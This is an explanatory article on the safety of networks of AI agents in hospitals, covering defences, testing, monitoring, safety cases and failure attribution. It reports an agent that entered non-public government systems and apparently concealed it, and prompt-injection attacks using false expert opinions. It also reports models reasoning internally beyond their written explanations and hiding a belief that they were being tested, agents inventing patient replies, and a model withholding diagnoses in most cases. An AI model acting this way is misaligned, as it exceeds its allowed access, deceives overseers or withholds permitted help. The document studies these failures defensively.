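A hospital can protect only the connections it knows about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios news article, reports a survey of 250 healthcare leaders in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. In the same survey, 28% of organisations already had agents in production. Imprivata, which sells digital security, commissioned the survey. The 72% figure includes ordinary AI tools as well as agents, and it doesn't show how many unapproved agents there are or what they can access.

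Axios gives an example of a data leak that happened without an attack. In 2024, a transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The agent had a valid invitation and a list of recipients, and it was operating normally.

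In another case, an agent acted more independently. Axios, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia entered non-public parts of a government network that held information on the national health programme. The agent also appeared to try to conceal what it had done.

### What each defence stops, and what it costs

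Least privilege means that each agent gets only the access its task requires. A compromised fracture detector with no access to patient records cannot search them. This is easy to get wrong. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), an executive's account of nine agents at their healthcare technology company, reports that one agent's startup file contained 12 keys to outside services, and that any program on the same machine could read another file with all of that agent's credentials. The company fixed these problems on the day it found them. Its planned design keeps the keys in a separate program that makes requests for the agent. An attacker who took over the agent could still make requests through that program, but could not steal the keys.

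An Imprivata executive suggests going further and making an agent's access expire after a set time. Neither measure stops an agent from receiving data in a message that it could not have looked up itself. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that checks whether each recipient may see the information. It reduced unauthorised disclosures from 96.7% to 29.3% and let through 94.1% of the permitted ones. Removing all sensitive information prevented leaks about as well but let through only 20.5% of what the recipients were allowed to have. In a hospital, the missing information could be that the patient takes a blood thinner that makes a procedure dangerous. In almost all the leaks that got past the filter, it had failed to recognise the information as sensitive.

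Developers can also try to separate data from instructions, for example by marking outside text as untrusted. Maiti calls this the most brittle part of the company's design because it depends on the model following the marking. Other defenses search for injected commands. PromptArmor, the best of these detectors that Sakib and colleagues tested, still let 10% to 24% of attacks succeed, mainly because a false expert opinion contains no command to find. Two other detectors withheld an answer whenever they flagged a record, so an attacker could stop the system from answering by planting an obvious injection.

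Sakib and colleagues took another approach because they noticed that models could usually recognise the false text when they examined it separately. Their software divides a record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement supports the panel's answer, the software checks every judgement against the findings, removes those that fail and asks the panel again. This reduced the attack success rate to between 4% and 7% and cost about $2 per 1,000 records. An attacker who could rewrite the text after seeing each answer still succeeded in about 30% of cases.

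The main drawback of the defence is that it also removes good advice. On the hardest set of questions, a panel was right 37% of the time without help and 83% with a correct note from an expert. With the defence switched on, it was right 52% of the time, because the software removed correct notes that the model could not confirm. A hospital would lose a specialist's opinion when it most needed one. The method also accepts all findings as true. If a compromised detector reports "no fracture", the software would probably treat that as a finding and use it to reject a doctor's correct judgement.

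A simpler protection for messages between programs is a field that accepts only values from a fixed list. Such a field cannot carry an instruction to the next agent, though it can still carry a wrong answer.

A digital signature shows which program sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Maiti describes a laboratory test in which someone took control of an agent by changing a display name to match its owner's, which a verified identity would have prevented. But *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on agents in computing centres, points out that a correctly authenticated agent can still act outside its task after reading malicious input, and its false message would have a valid signature. Provenance, a record of where each statement came from, is more useful in that case because it could show that an "expert consensus" came from an outside letter. However, strict rules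 could delay care, since a hospital that refused unsigned files might have to turn away an urgent scan from a clinic with older equipment.

Isolation limits what a compromised agent can reach. Maiti's design runs each agent in a sealed environment and allows it to contact only approved addresses. This adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible because the model takes at least half a second to respond. However, the company was still moving to the full design when Maiti described it, and the claim that it covers nine of 11 known attack patterns comes from matching defences to attacks on paper, not from tests. The company also uses an agent to inspect the others. That agent can log in to all nine machines, so it is the most valuable target.

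A hospital can also cut off an agent once it misbehaves. Chen and colleagues did this by giving agents a personality questionnaire, watching the suspicious ones and blocking their messages if they did something harmful. Safety scores recovered to within 1% to 3% of their original level. But an attacker could tell an agent to answer the questionnaire innocently. Blocking an agent also removes whatever it contributed to care, so if it was the only one checking for drug interactions, somebody else has to take over.

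Human approval is the last defence before an act that nobody can undo, such as giving a drug or emailing a record outside the hospital. It takes staff time and can delay urgent treatment. It also comes too late to stop leaks between agents while they prepare the case. Approving a summary may add little protection, because an injected note can corrupt the summary too, so the person needs to see the original evidence. For example, faint text in a scan may change a model's output, but a radiologist who opens the image can still see the tumour.

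## Can a network be shown to be safe before it is used?

Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that using it helps patients. A network can meet its specification without helping anyone, because the specification may require the wrong thing. Monitoring starts once the hospital relies on the network, and it can reveal problems that appear as patients, staff and software change.

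| | For a single algorithm | For a network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Output has the right format, and accuracy on a fixed set of cases is high enough | Messages also reach the right program in the right order, and no agent exceeds its permissions |
| Validation | Patients do better when doctors use it | Patients do better under the whole arrangement, though the result won't show which part helped |
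| Monitoring | Its accuracy, or the mix of patients, has changed | The final results have changed, and stored messages may show at which hand-off |

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports an example of validation with real patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan primary care facilities to work with or without an LLM, and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the LLM's favour, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the LLM may have made no difference. Reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the LLM. Because the LLM only advised clinicians, the trial can't show that a network acting without them is safe.

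### How many cases a test would need

A network of six components, each with four versions, has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible configurations, and a fault may appear in only one of them.

Showing that even one configuration is safe takes many test cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. To show that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a hospital therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases in total.

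A department with 200 cases a day would need five months to test one configuration. Testing all 4,096 would take about 123 million cases, or almost 1,700 years.

A hospital runs only one configuration at a time, but if each of the six components gets an update every three months, that configuration changes about every 15 days. The network handles only about 3,000 cases in that time, enough to show a failure rate below roughly 1 in 1,000.

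The same rule applies to safety reports. The Kenyan trial had about 4,700 patients in the LLM group and found no serious adverse events due to the LLM. If the cases were independent, that result would still be compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 1,600.

Cases are often not independent, because one wrong scanner setting can spoil thousands of images in the same way. An overall rate can also hide a problem in a small group. If children make up 1% of the 30,000 cases, the test includes 300 children and can show only that their failure rate is below 1 in 100.

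Engineers sometimes test just enough configurations to include every pair of versions, which takes about 20 configurations here. This could reveal that a new detector doesn't work with an old version of the routing software, but it could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions are used together.

### Chaining guarantees

Contract reasoning reduces the amount of testing needed by examining each component separately. A component's contract guarantees a property of its output if its input meets a condition. If one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's condition, engineers can chain the two contracts. Here are invented contracts for an image-quality check followed by a fracture detector.

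| Component | Condition on the input | Guarantee about the output |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check | The file opens, and the header gives the body part as the wrist | Every image it passes on is sharp and shows the whole wrist |
| Fracture detector | The image is sharp and shows the whole wrist of an adult | It flags at least 95% of fractures |

Under these contracts, the detector requires an adult's X-ray, but the quality check doesn't guarantee the patient's age, so a child's wrist X-ray could reach the detector even though the detector's guarantee doesn't cover it. The hospital can find this gap by comparing the contracts, before it tests any images, and fix it by adding an age check.

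A real quality check also makes mistakes, so its guarantee has to be a percentage. Suppose that at least 98% of the fractured wrists it passes on have adequate images. The detector misses at most 5% of those fractures, but it might miss all of the fractures in the other 2% of images. The chain therefore misses at most

0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9%

of the fractures that reach the detector. The 98% must hold for patients with fractures, and a manufacturer may have measured it on everyone. People with a broken wrist may find it harder to position the hand. If only 94% of their images are adequate, the limit rises to 10.7%. Neither limit includes fractures in images that the check rejects, so the hospital also needs someone to repeat those X-rays.

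With contracts, the hospital has to test 24 component versions instead of 4,096 configurations. But six components that each break their contract once in 10,000 cases could together cause six failures in 10,000 cases. To keep the whole network below 1 in 10,000, each component must fail less than once in 60,000 cases. Showing that takes 180,000 failure-free cases per version, or 4.3 million in all. That is far fewer than the 123 million needed to test every configuration, but probably still too many for one hospital. These tests also give 95% confidence in each component separately, not in all six at once.

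The method works only if the contracts include everything that later steps need. For example, the chain of individually best models had no check that the diagnosing agent had enough information. Contracts for LLMs are especially hard to write, because software cannot easily check a condition such as "the summary is faithful".

A contract can also omit what happens after a step is finished. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. An agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range, and closes the task. Each step may be acceptable on its own, but if the closed task held the only reminder, nobody will notice if the patient misses the rescheduled test.

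The missing condition is that a task may close only if another reminder exists. Liu and Liu propose a ledger of obligations, each with a deadline and a responsible person. The test would stay on the ledger until someone reviewed a result from the right patient, or a clinician cancelled the test and recorded why.

### What software can prove

Some safety properties can be shown without testing a sample of cases, because ordinary software can enforce them every time. If the only route to the pharmacy runs through a program that rejects doses above a limit, an LLM can't order a larger dose, whatever it writes. Engineers can prove this by examining the program and its connections, without understanding the LLM.

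| Property | How software enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The receiver rejects messages with missing or invalid fields | A field contains a valid but wrong value |
| Permissions | The record system refuses requests outside the agent's role | An agent misuses access it is supposed to have |
| Dose limits | The pharmacy program rejects doses too high for the recorded weight | The recorded weight is wrong, or the patient needs a different drug |
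| Order of steps | The scheduler books a scan with contrast dye only after a kidney test | The kidney test is from before the patient became ill |

No such proof exists for a diagnosis. A program can calculate whether one dose is larger than another, but nobody has a formula that defines a fracture in terms of pixels. Developers have to compare the detector's answers with those of experts on a sample of X-rays, so the 3/n rule applies again and any mistakes the experts make affect the results.

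Liu and Liu propose putting enforcement in a supervisory service that the agent can't alter. Fixed rules there would check deadlines, responsible owners, prohibited actions and failed attempts to contact a patient. Unclear findings would go to a clinician. *Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems* describes a similar division, in which LLM agents propose actions from a fixed set and a separate validator applies a policy that the agents can't change. A fallback program handles only the kinds of breakdown its designers included.

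These rules prevent particular kinds of harm, but they don't make a network useful, since a network that never ordered a drug would satisfy every dose limit.

### Testing agents on simulated and real cases

Many tests of medical LLMs use exam questions, which provide all the relevant facts at once. *AgentClinic* turned such questions into simulated consultations in which the agent had to ask for the facts. Accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its level on the original questions.

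*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, July 2026) proposes scoring the whole course of a case as well as the final answer. The three proposed measures are whether each action is clinically sensible at that point, whether the agent avoids unsafe steps, and whether it avoids wasting resources. An agent that correctly diagnosed a young woman's appendicitis would still lose marks for ordering a CT scan without checking whether she was pregnant, or for ordering a long list of unnecessary blood tests.

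Doctors can reasonably differ on whether to start with a scan or a surgeon's opinion, so the proposal replaces the single right answer with a range of acceptable practice, which panels of clinicians would define and update. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model–Based Decision* adds that a different answer must still be safe and supported by the evidence. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue for such tests but do not present results from a working one. They admit that the tests will be expensive and that agents may learn to score well without becoming more useful.

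Part of their evidence comes from *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the proposal. The study compared Llama-4 working alone with OpenManus, an agent system that runs on Llama-4 and can search the web, run code and edit files. No real patients took part, and in the simulated consultations another LLM played the patient.

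| Test | Cases | Llama-4 alone | Best version of OpenManus | Tokens used, relative to Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations based on exam questions | 214 | 51.4% | 60.3% | 12 times |
| Consultations based on hospital records | 200 | 21.0% | 28.0% | 12 times |
| Consultations with images on request | 120 | 30.0% | 29.2% | 12 times |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 862 | 23.2% | 30.3% | 106 times |
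| Expert-level biology and medicine questions | 222 | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14 times |

Only the improvement on the multiple-choice questions was statistically significant. The table also flatters OpenManus slightly, since it shows the best of several versions.

GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% on the multiple-choice questions but only 1.4% on the consultations based on exam questions. In the consultations with images, it gave no diagnosis more than 93% of the time, which the researchers attribute to its safety restrictions. The test scored a missing diagnosis the same as a wrong one, but a hospital could pass cases without a diagnosis to a doctor.

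The best argument for scoring the process is that a test that scored only the diagnosis would have missed the agents' inventions. OpenManus often invented a patient's reply or a test result. In the consultations based on exam questions, its most accurate version did this 461 times, and 94 of the inventions got past a filter and affected 77 of the 214 cases. Yet diagnoses were not significantly less accurate in the affected cases.

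The study's headline figure, that safeguards removed 89.9% of fabrications, is too high. It seems to come from comparing the fabrications that remained in the improved version with all those the original version produced. Within the improved version, the filter blocked 814 of 986 fabrications, or 83%.

These were 2025 models. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each agent worked in a copy of a health record system that held altered data from real patients, and needed an average of 27 tool calls per task. Scripts then checked whether the record contained, for example, a prescription for the right drug at the right dose. LLMs graded much of the reasoning and the written notes.

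GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. When GPT-5.5 attempted every task three times, it succeeded all three times on only 28% of them. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, it would have done so on about 10%. The agent was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score on 100 independent tasks would show only that the failure rate was below about 3%.

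Longer tasks seem to be harder. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports that older models scored at most about 70% on MedAgentBench, whose 300 tasks mostly involve a single step. An agent can also complete a task unsafely. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark on which agents finished 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on the quality of triage.

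Two other agents have more encouraging results. TU Dresden (2026) reports that MIRA, an agent that works within the health record, diagnosed real patient cases with high accuracy. The head of the university's hospital says the central question is still how to integrate such systems safely. Nature Asia reports that Google's AMIE planned patients' care as well as doctors did in simulated visits. AMIE's developers say it needs more work before clinical use.

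### Running without affecting care

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the software on current patients but hides the output from the staff who treat them. *STEP* (2026) presents software for running silent trials in pathology. It explains that these trials can test accuracy, reliability and whether results arrive early enough to be useful, and it cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. mivision reports that Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance on silent trials, wants hospitals to be required to run one before they adopt an AI tool.

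*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a children's hospital's silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. Over six months, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians and later compared them with the actual stays. Clinicians therefore couldn't change a patient's treatment in response to a prediction, which could have distorted the accuracy figures.

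Tests on old records can look similar but establish less. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared an LLM's suggestions with what doctors had prescribed during 493 past admissions. The LLM's suggestions agreed more closely with a set of prescribing rules than the doctors' prescriptions did. The researchers warn that this is not evidence of safety, because they didn't measure what happened to patients. A test on old records also can't show whether the data would have arrived in time.

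Silent trials suit networks that only read and sort. The rare-disease screening system *RESCUE*, for example, could run without changing anyone's care. Silent trials are less suitable for a network that orders tests, because if an agent requests a CT scan that the doctors didn't order, the next agent will have no scan to read. If the agent and the doctors chose the same next step 90% of the time, only 59% of cases would still be on the same path after five steps, and those would probably be the straightforward ones.

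Nobody seems to have published a silent trial of a network whose agents act on one another's clinical conclusions. Such a trial could still find missing data, late messages and wrong first steps. To learn how the later steps work, a hospital would need to test the network on simulated patients and then run a trial in which a doctor approves each action.

### Watching the network after release

Neither kind of trial can anticipate every later change, so monitoring has to continue after release, but research systems rarely include it. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of healthcare agents from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 98% had no way to detect a gradual change in performance.

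*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of an agent in real use. The agent, Hyperscribe, turns audio of consultations into updates to the patient's record. Before release, 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, and the team used controlled experiments to decide whether to release each change. Over three months of live use, error reports fell from 79% of users' feedback to 30%, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%.

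The team attributes the improvement to its repairs, which is plausible, though Shah works for the company that makes the agent. But there were only 107 pieces of feedback, and they don't measure how often the agent made mistakes, because users may stop reporting errors they have become used to. A hospital could estimate the error rate better by checking a random sample of records, including ones nobody complained about.

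Networks also need monitoring for events that come before an injury. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* lists near misses, failures to call for help, outdated recommendations that an agent keeps following, and failed hand-offs between agents and people. Liu and Liu add that comparing a network only with its own past will miss faults present from the start. They would, where possible, compare its patients with similar patients whose care people manage.

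### Writing down the case for autonomy

A hospital still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting a network act without approval. Liu and Liu propose recording the decision in two documents. An automation scope of practice lists what the software may do and under what conditions. An autonomy safety case is a structured argument that links each permission to evidence from that deployment and states the remaining risks.

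*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* explains how a hospital could write a scope of practice. The hospital would split the work into tasks and rate each one by clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can check the result, and how much it depends on a doctor's judgement. Some tasks, such as treatment decisions that could cause irreversible harm, would stay with doctors.

A safety case for part of Athni's emergency network might look like this.

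| Part of the case | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Permission | Lower an adult's priority for a room, without approval, when the detector reports a simple wrist fracture |
| Evidence | A silent trial on this hospital's scanners with the current version of every component |
| Remaining risk | The detector calls some complex fractures simple |
| Rescue | A nurse reassesses anyone who has waited an hour |
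| Withdrawal | The permission ends if any component changes, or if radiologists find two such errors in a month |

In their paper on long-running agents, Liu and Liu also want the safety case to show that people can take over. They propose interrupting an agent partway through a patient's case and measuring how quickly a clinician can work out what it has done and what remains to do. If the agent creates more work than its supervisors can handle, the hospital should reduce its permissions or add staff, not switch off safety alerts. The American Medical Association has taken a compatible position, which Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, summarises as requiring agents to earn clinical authority through evidence.

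The main objection is that a hospital can decide to use a network first and write the safety case afterwards. It may then collect favourable evidence and describe every problem as an acceptable risk. This happened with the Nimrod, a British aircraft. After one caught fire in 2006 and 14 people died, Charles Haddon-Cave found in his official review (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

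Hospitals could easily repeat this mistake. Liu and Liu want the hospital to own the safety case because it knows its own staff and workflow, but it may already have paid for the network when it makes that case. Their framework is untested, so no evidence yet shows that it leads hospitals to refuse unsafe permissions. A hospital could make refusal more likely by publishing the required error rates before the silent trial begins and letting an independent reviewer veto permissions.

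## Can anyone tell why a network reached its decision?

If a patient waits four hours because software labeled a complex fracture as simple, different people will want different explanations. The detector's developer wants to know why the model produced that label. The hospital's safety team wants to know which program caused the delay. The doctor who finally sees the patient mainly wants to know whether the label is right, and can check by looking at the X-ray, without understanding the software.

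### Why did one model give its output?

For an image, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the model's output. *Beyond Single Systems* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the ethics of connected agents in radiology, warns that these maps can be unstable, may not correspond to anything clinically meaningful, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Even an accurate map shows only a location, so a coloured patch on the wrist could mean that the model responded to a fracture line, an old injury or the edge of a plaster cast.

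Some hospitals don't get a heat map even when the software can produce one. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (Hillis, Visser and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that detects fluid around the lungs. The version sold in the European Union includes a heat map, but the US version, which the FDA cleared for triage, only marks which cases are positive.

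LLMs can also write out their reasoning. This is easier to read than a heat map, and a doctor may spot a mistake in it, such as a reference to the wrong side of the body. But the reasoning is also generated text, and it need not describe what produced the answer. The models in *Mirage*, for example, described details of images they had never received.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One reason, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that more of a model's thinking now happens internally rather than in its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A clear written explanation of a diagnosis may therefore omit what determined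 it.

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by examining a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, but it now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools for translating a network's internal activity into text. One model is trained to describe the activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. Even so, the tool revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this finding.

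In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves, proposing as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. But knowing what each neuron responds to would not immediately explain why one wrist X-ray got the wrong label. These methods also require access to the inside of the model, which a hospital that buys a finished product usually doesn't have.

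### Replaying a case with one message changed

A hospital can often find out which program caused a bad result without understanding any of the models. It restores the case to the point just before one message, replaces that message with a better one, and reruns the later programs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it turns failure into success, and attributes the failure to the earliest such mistake.

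This is easiest to see in a short chain. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a nine-agent design from the Mayo Clinic for trauma imaging, a proof of concept that has not been prospectively validated. A hypothetical chain of the same kind has four steps: a program checks the quality of a wrist X-ray, a detector labels the fracture, an LLM writes a report from the label, and a second LLM uses the report to set the patient's priority. The fracture is complex, but the patient gets a low priority.

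LLMs can give different answers to the same input, so staff should run each replay several times. They also need a control, because the chain might have done better on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo, which means replaying the original message in the same way and subtracting its success rate:

gain = success rate with the new message − success rate with the original message

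Suppose staff run 20 replays of each kind.

| Step | Original message | New message | High priority with original | High priority with new | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check | "Adequate" | "Repeat the side view" | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Detector | "Simple fracture, confidence 55%" | "Complex fracture" | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 80 points |
| Report writer | "Simple fracture" | "Simple fracture, confidence 55%" | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 50 points |
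| Priority agent | "Low priority" | "High priority" | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100 points |

Changing the last message always works because that message sets the outcome directly, so its success doesn't show where the error began. The detector made the earliest mistake that the replays can confirm. The report writer didn't introduce the error, but it dropped the confidence score. Restoring the score made the priority agent more cautious in half of the replays, and doing so may be much easier than improving the detector. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their measure identifies an effective place to intervene, which may not be the original cause.

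Staff can't replay the quality check because nobody took a second side view. This limitation is more serious in medicine than in most software, since a replay can't produce a scan that was never taken or show how the patient would have responded to another treatment. Staff also have to replay the case in an isolated copy of the network, or the programs might send out real orders.

Changing one message at a time can miss a cause. In a hypothetical case from Salehi and colleagues, a CT agent finds a possible nodule on the lining of a lung cancer patient's chest, and a PET agent flags a spot in a vertebra. A staging agent concludes that the cancer is stage IVA, and the next agent recommends drug treatment instead of surgery. Either a cancerous nodule in the lining or a single bone metastasis is enough for that stage. If the staging agent counted both findings as cancer, deleting only one would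 not change the stage or the recommendation, and someone comparing the replays could wrongly conclude that neither finding mattered.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest sets of changes that repair a failure, and finds that replaying single events does this poorly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead divides the credit with Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. In the cancer case, deleting the nodule changes the stage only if the bone finding has already been deleted, so each finding gets half the credit. The method has passed tests on synthetic examples, where the right answer was known.

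Blame also depends on what each program was supposed to do. Suppose the wrist chain included another program that was supposed to reread the X-ray and correct the detector, but failed to. Zhang's team would still blame the detector. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the program that reread the image, because the chain could have recovered until that point. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses rules of responsibility to separate the step that introduced an error from those that only passed it on or exposed it. *ReCast* (2026) notes that the remaining steps may also contain errors, so a hospital should investigate more than the step a definition selects.

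### How well can software assign blame?

Replaying every step of every failure is slow, so researchers have tested whether an LLM can read the record and identify the faulty step. None of the studies is clinical, and most of the failures come from agents answering general research questions or writing software.

| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
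| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues, 2026, automatically built systems | 125 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, 2026, hand-built system | 58 | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For example, the software in Chen's study had the correct answer to each task, while the software in Bakish's did not.

Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, the first large collection of such failures. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When GPT-4o read a whole log from an automatically built system, it found the step that caused the failure less often than random guessing would have.

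*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection. Its software first draws a graph of what each step took from earlier ones. It then works backwards from the failure, and attributes the failure to an earlier step only if the log contains evidence that the error was already present at that step.

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. When reading the whole log without knowing the answer, GPT-4o found the right step in 13.5% of cases from the automatically built systems, while Claude Opus 5 found it in 46.4%. The graph method raised this to 55.2%, or 11 more cases. On the hand-built system, it found the right step in only two more cases than Opus 5 did by reading the log one step at a time. Logs from that system have up to 130 steps and the others at most ten, so a long hospital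 case would probably be difficult too.

Software can also score well at identifying the step that caused a failure without analyzing what went wrong. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test collections. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method outperforms a rule based only on a step's position.

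Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failures in a simulated online shop and propose one corrected action for each. Instead of using expert labels, they replayed each case to see whether the correction worked. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures weren't repaired by any model. The study included only failures that recurred reliably, so mistakes that an agent doesn't repeat could be harder to diagnose.

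A hospital shouldn't rely on such software to settle what happened to one patient, but the software may be more useful across many cases. In Zhang's study, all three methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system made decisive errors most often, even though they were usually wrong about the exact step. A safety team could use such counts to decide which agent to examine first.

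### What a clinical trace must hold

A trace, the stored record of a case, needs to include what each program received as well as what it produced. In Chen and colleagues' study, removing the inputs and the description of the system cut the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 17%. They also found that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a log of outputs alone was not enough to assign blame reliably. In the wrist case, such a log would show that the priority agent returned "low", but not what else it had received and ignored.

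| Part of the trace | What to store for the wrist X-ray | What it helps staff establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original examination | The unaltered image and header, with links to earlier images | Whether the fracture was visible |
| Versions | Every model, set of instructions, threshold and scanner setting in use at the time | Whether an update caused the problem |
| Messages | Each program's exact input and output, with times and any records it looked up | Where information disappeared |
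| Confidence | The detector's 55% and the cut-off that applied | Whether the label should have counted as doubtful |
| Dissent | Each agent's first answer, before any discussion | Whether an agent had recognised the complex fracture |
| Actions | Every order and alert, and who approved, changed or ignored it | What the network and the staff actually did |

MedLog, the logging system in the Bern intensive care unit, already stores many of these items. Dissent is easy to lose because a panel usually passes on a single answer. The automated audit of medical panels could detect when a minority of agents had been overruled only because it had access to the agents' discussions.

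Even a good trace leaves some questions unanswered. Salehi and colleagues imagine a stroke patient who does badly after doctors remove a clot. The investigation finds that a triage agent delayed the scan by eight minutes for a trauma case, that another agent accepted images blurred by movement, and that two measurements of the damaged brain tissue disagreed. A trace could establish each of these facts, but it could not explain the triage agent's choice if the manufacturer keeps the algorithm secret, or show whether the eight-minute delay affected the patient's outcome.

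Traces are also expensive to store securely because they contain the private data that agents exchange. If a manufacturer runs a model on its own computers and later withdraws the version the hospital used, the hospital can read the trace but can't replay the case.

### What a chain of summaries removes

If a hospital saves space by keeping only the final summary, often nobody can check that summary, because the material behind it is gone. Suppose a detector labels two X-rays "simple fracture", but one of them shows a complex fracture that it misread. Later programs that receive only the label cannot tell the two patients apart, however much reasoning they do.

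The later texts may also agree with one another. The report contains "simple fracture", and the summary mentions a "stable wrist injury suitable for routine review". A reviewer who compares the two will find that they match, although both are wrong. This is one reason errors became harder to detect along the chain in *The Hallucination Snowball*.

Omissions are even harder to notice. Salehi and colleagues describe another hypothetical example, in which agents prepare a patient's case for a tumour board. One agent writes that the patient is in good general condition, although the record mentions recent weight loss. Another collects 12 earlier scans but misses an MRI from a different hospital. Nothing in the finished presentation would reveal either problem. A doctor who remembered the MRI could ask about it, and a trace of the agent's searches would then show whether it had failed to find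 the scan or found it and left it out.

This is why each hand-off should include a link to the original evidence.

### Checking a result without an explanation

For many results, this link is more useful to a doctor than an account of the model's reasoning. Hillis and colleagues point out that radiologists can verify the output of many radiology algorithms because they can do the same tasks themselves. For example, a radiologist can look for a reported fracture on the X-ray without knowing how the algorithm detected it.

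A doctor can't check a predicted risk by looking at an image. If a model estimates a patient's risk of septic shock at 30%, the patient's outcome won't show whether the estimate was right either, because a 30% risk is compatible with both shock and no shock. The doctor can check that the inputs are correct, but otherwise has to rely on how accurate the model has been for similar patients.

Networks often mix the two kinds of output. In the stroke case, a radiologist could confirm a blocked artery on the angiogram fairly quickly. The estimate of how much brain tissue could still be saved depends on the manufacturer's processing of the scan, which is much harder to check by eye. The final recommendation combines both, and the doctors have little time to examine them separately.

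### Are well-tested drugs a fair comparison?

Salehi and colleagues argue that radiologists need to understand the reasoning behind a recommendation to judge its reliability and explain it to colleagues and patients. Otherwise, they may have to either accept the software's advice blindly or reject advice that could have helped. Networks make this problem worse because the interactions between agents are hard to understand as well as the agents themselves, which Salehi and colleagues call compound opacity.

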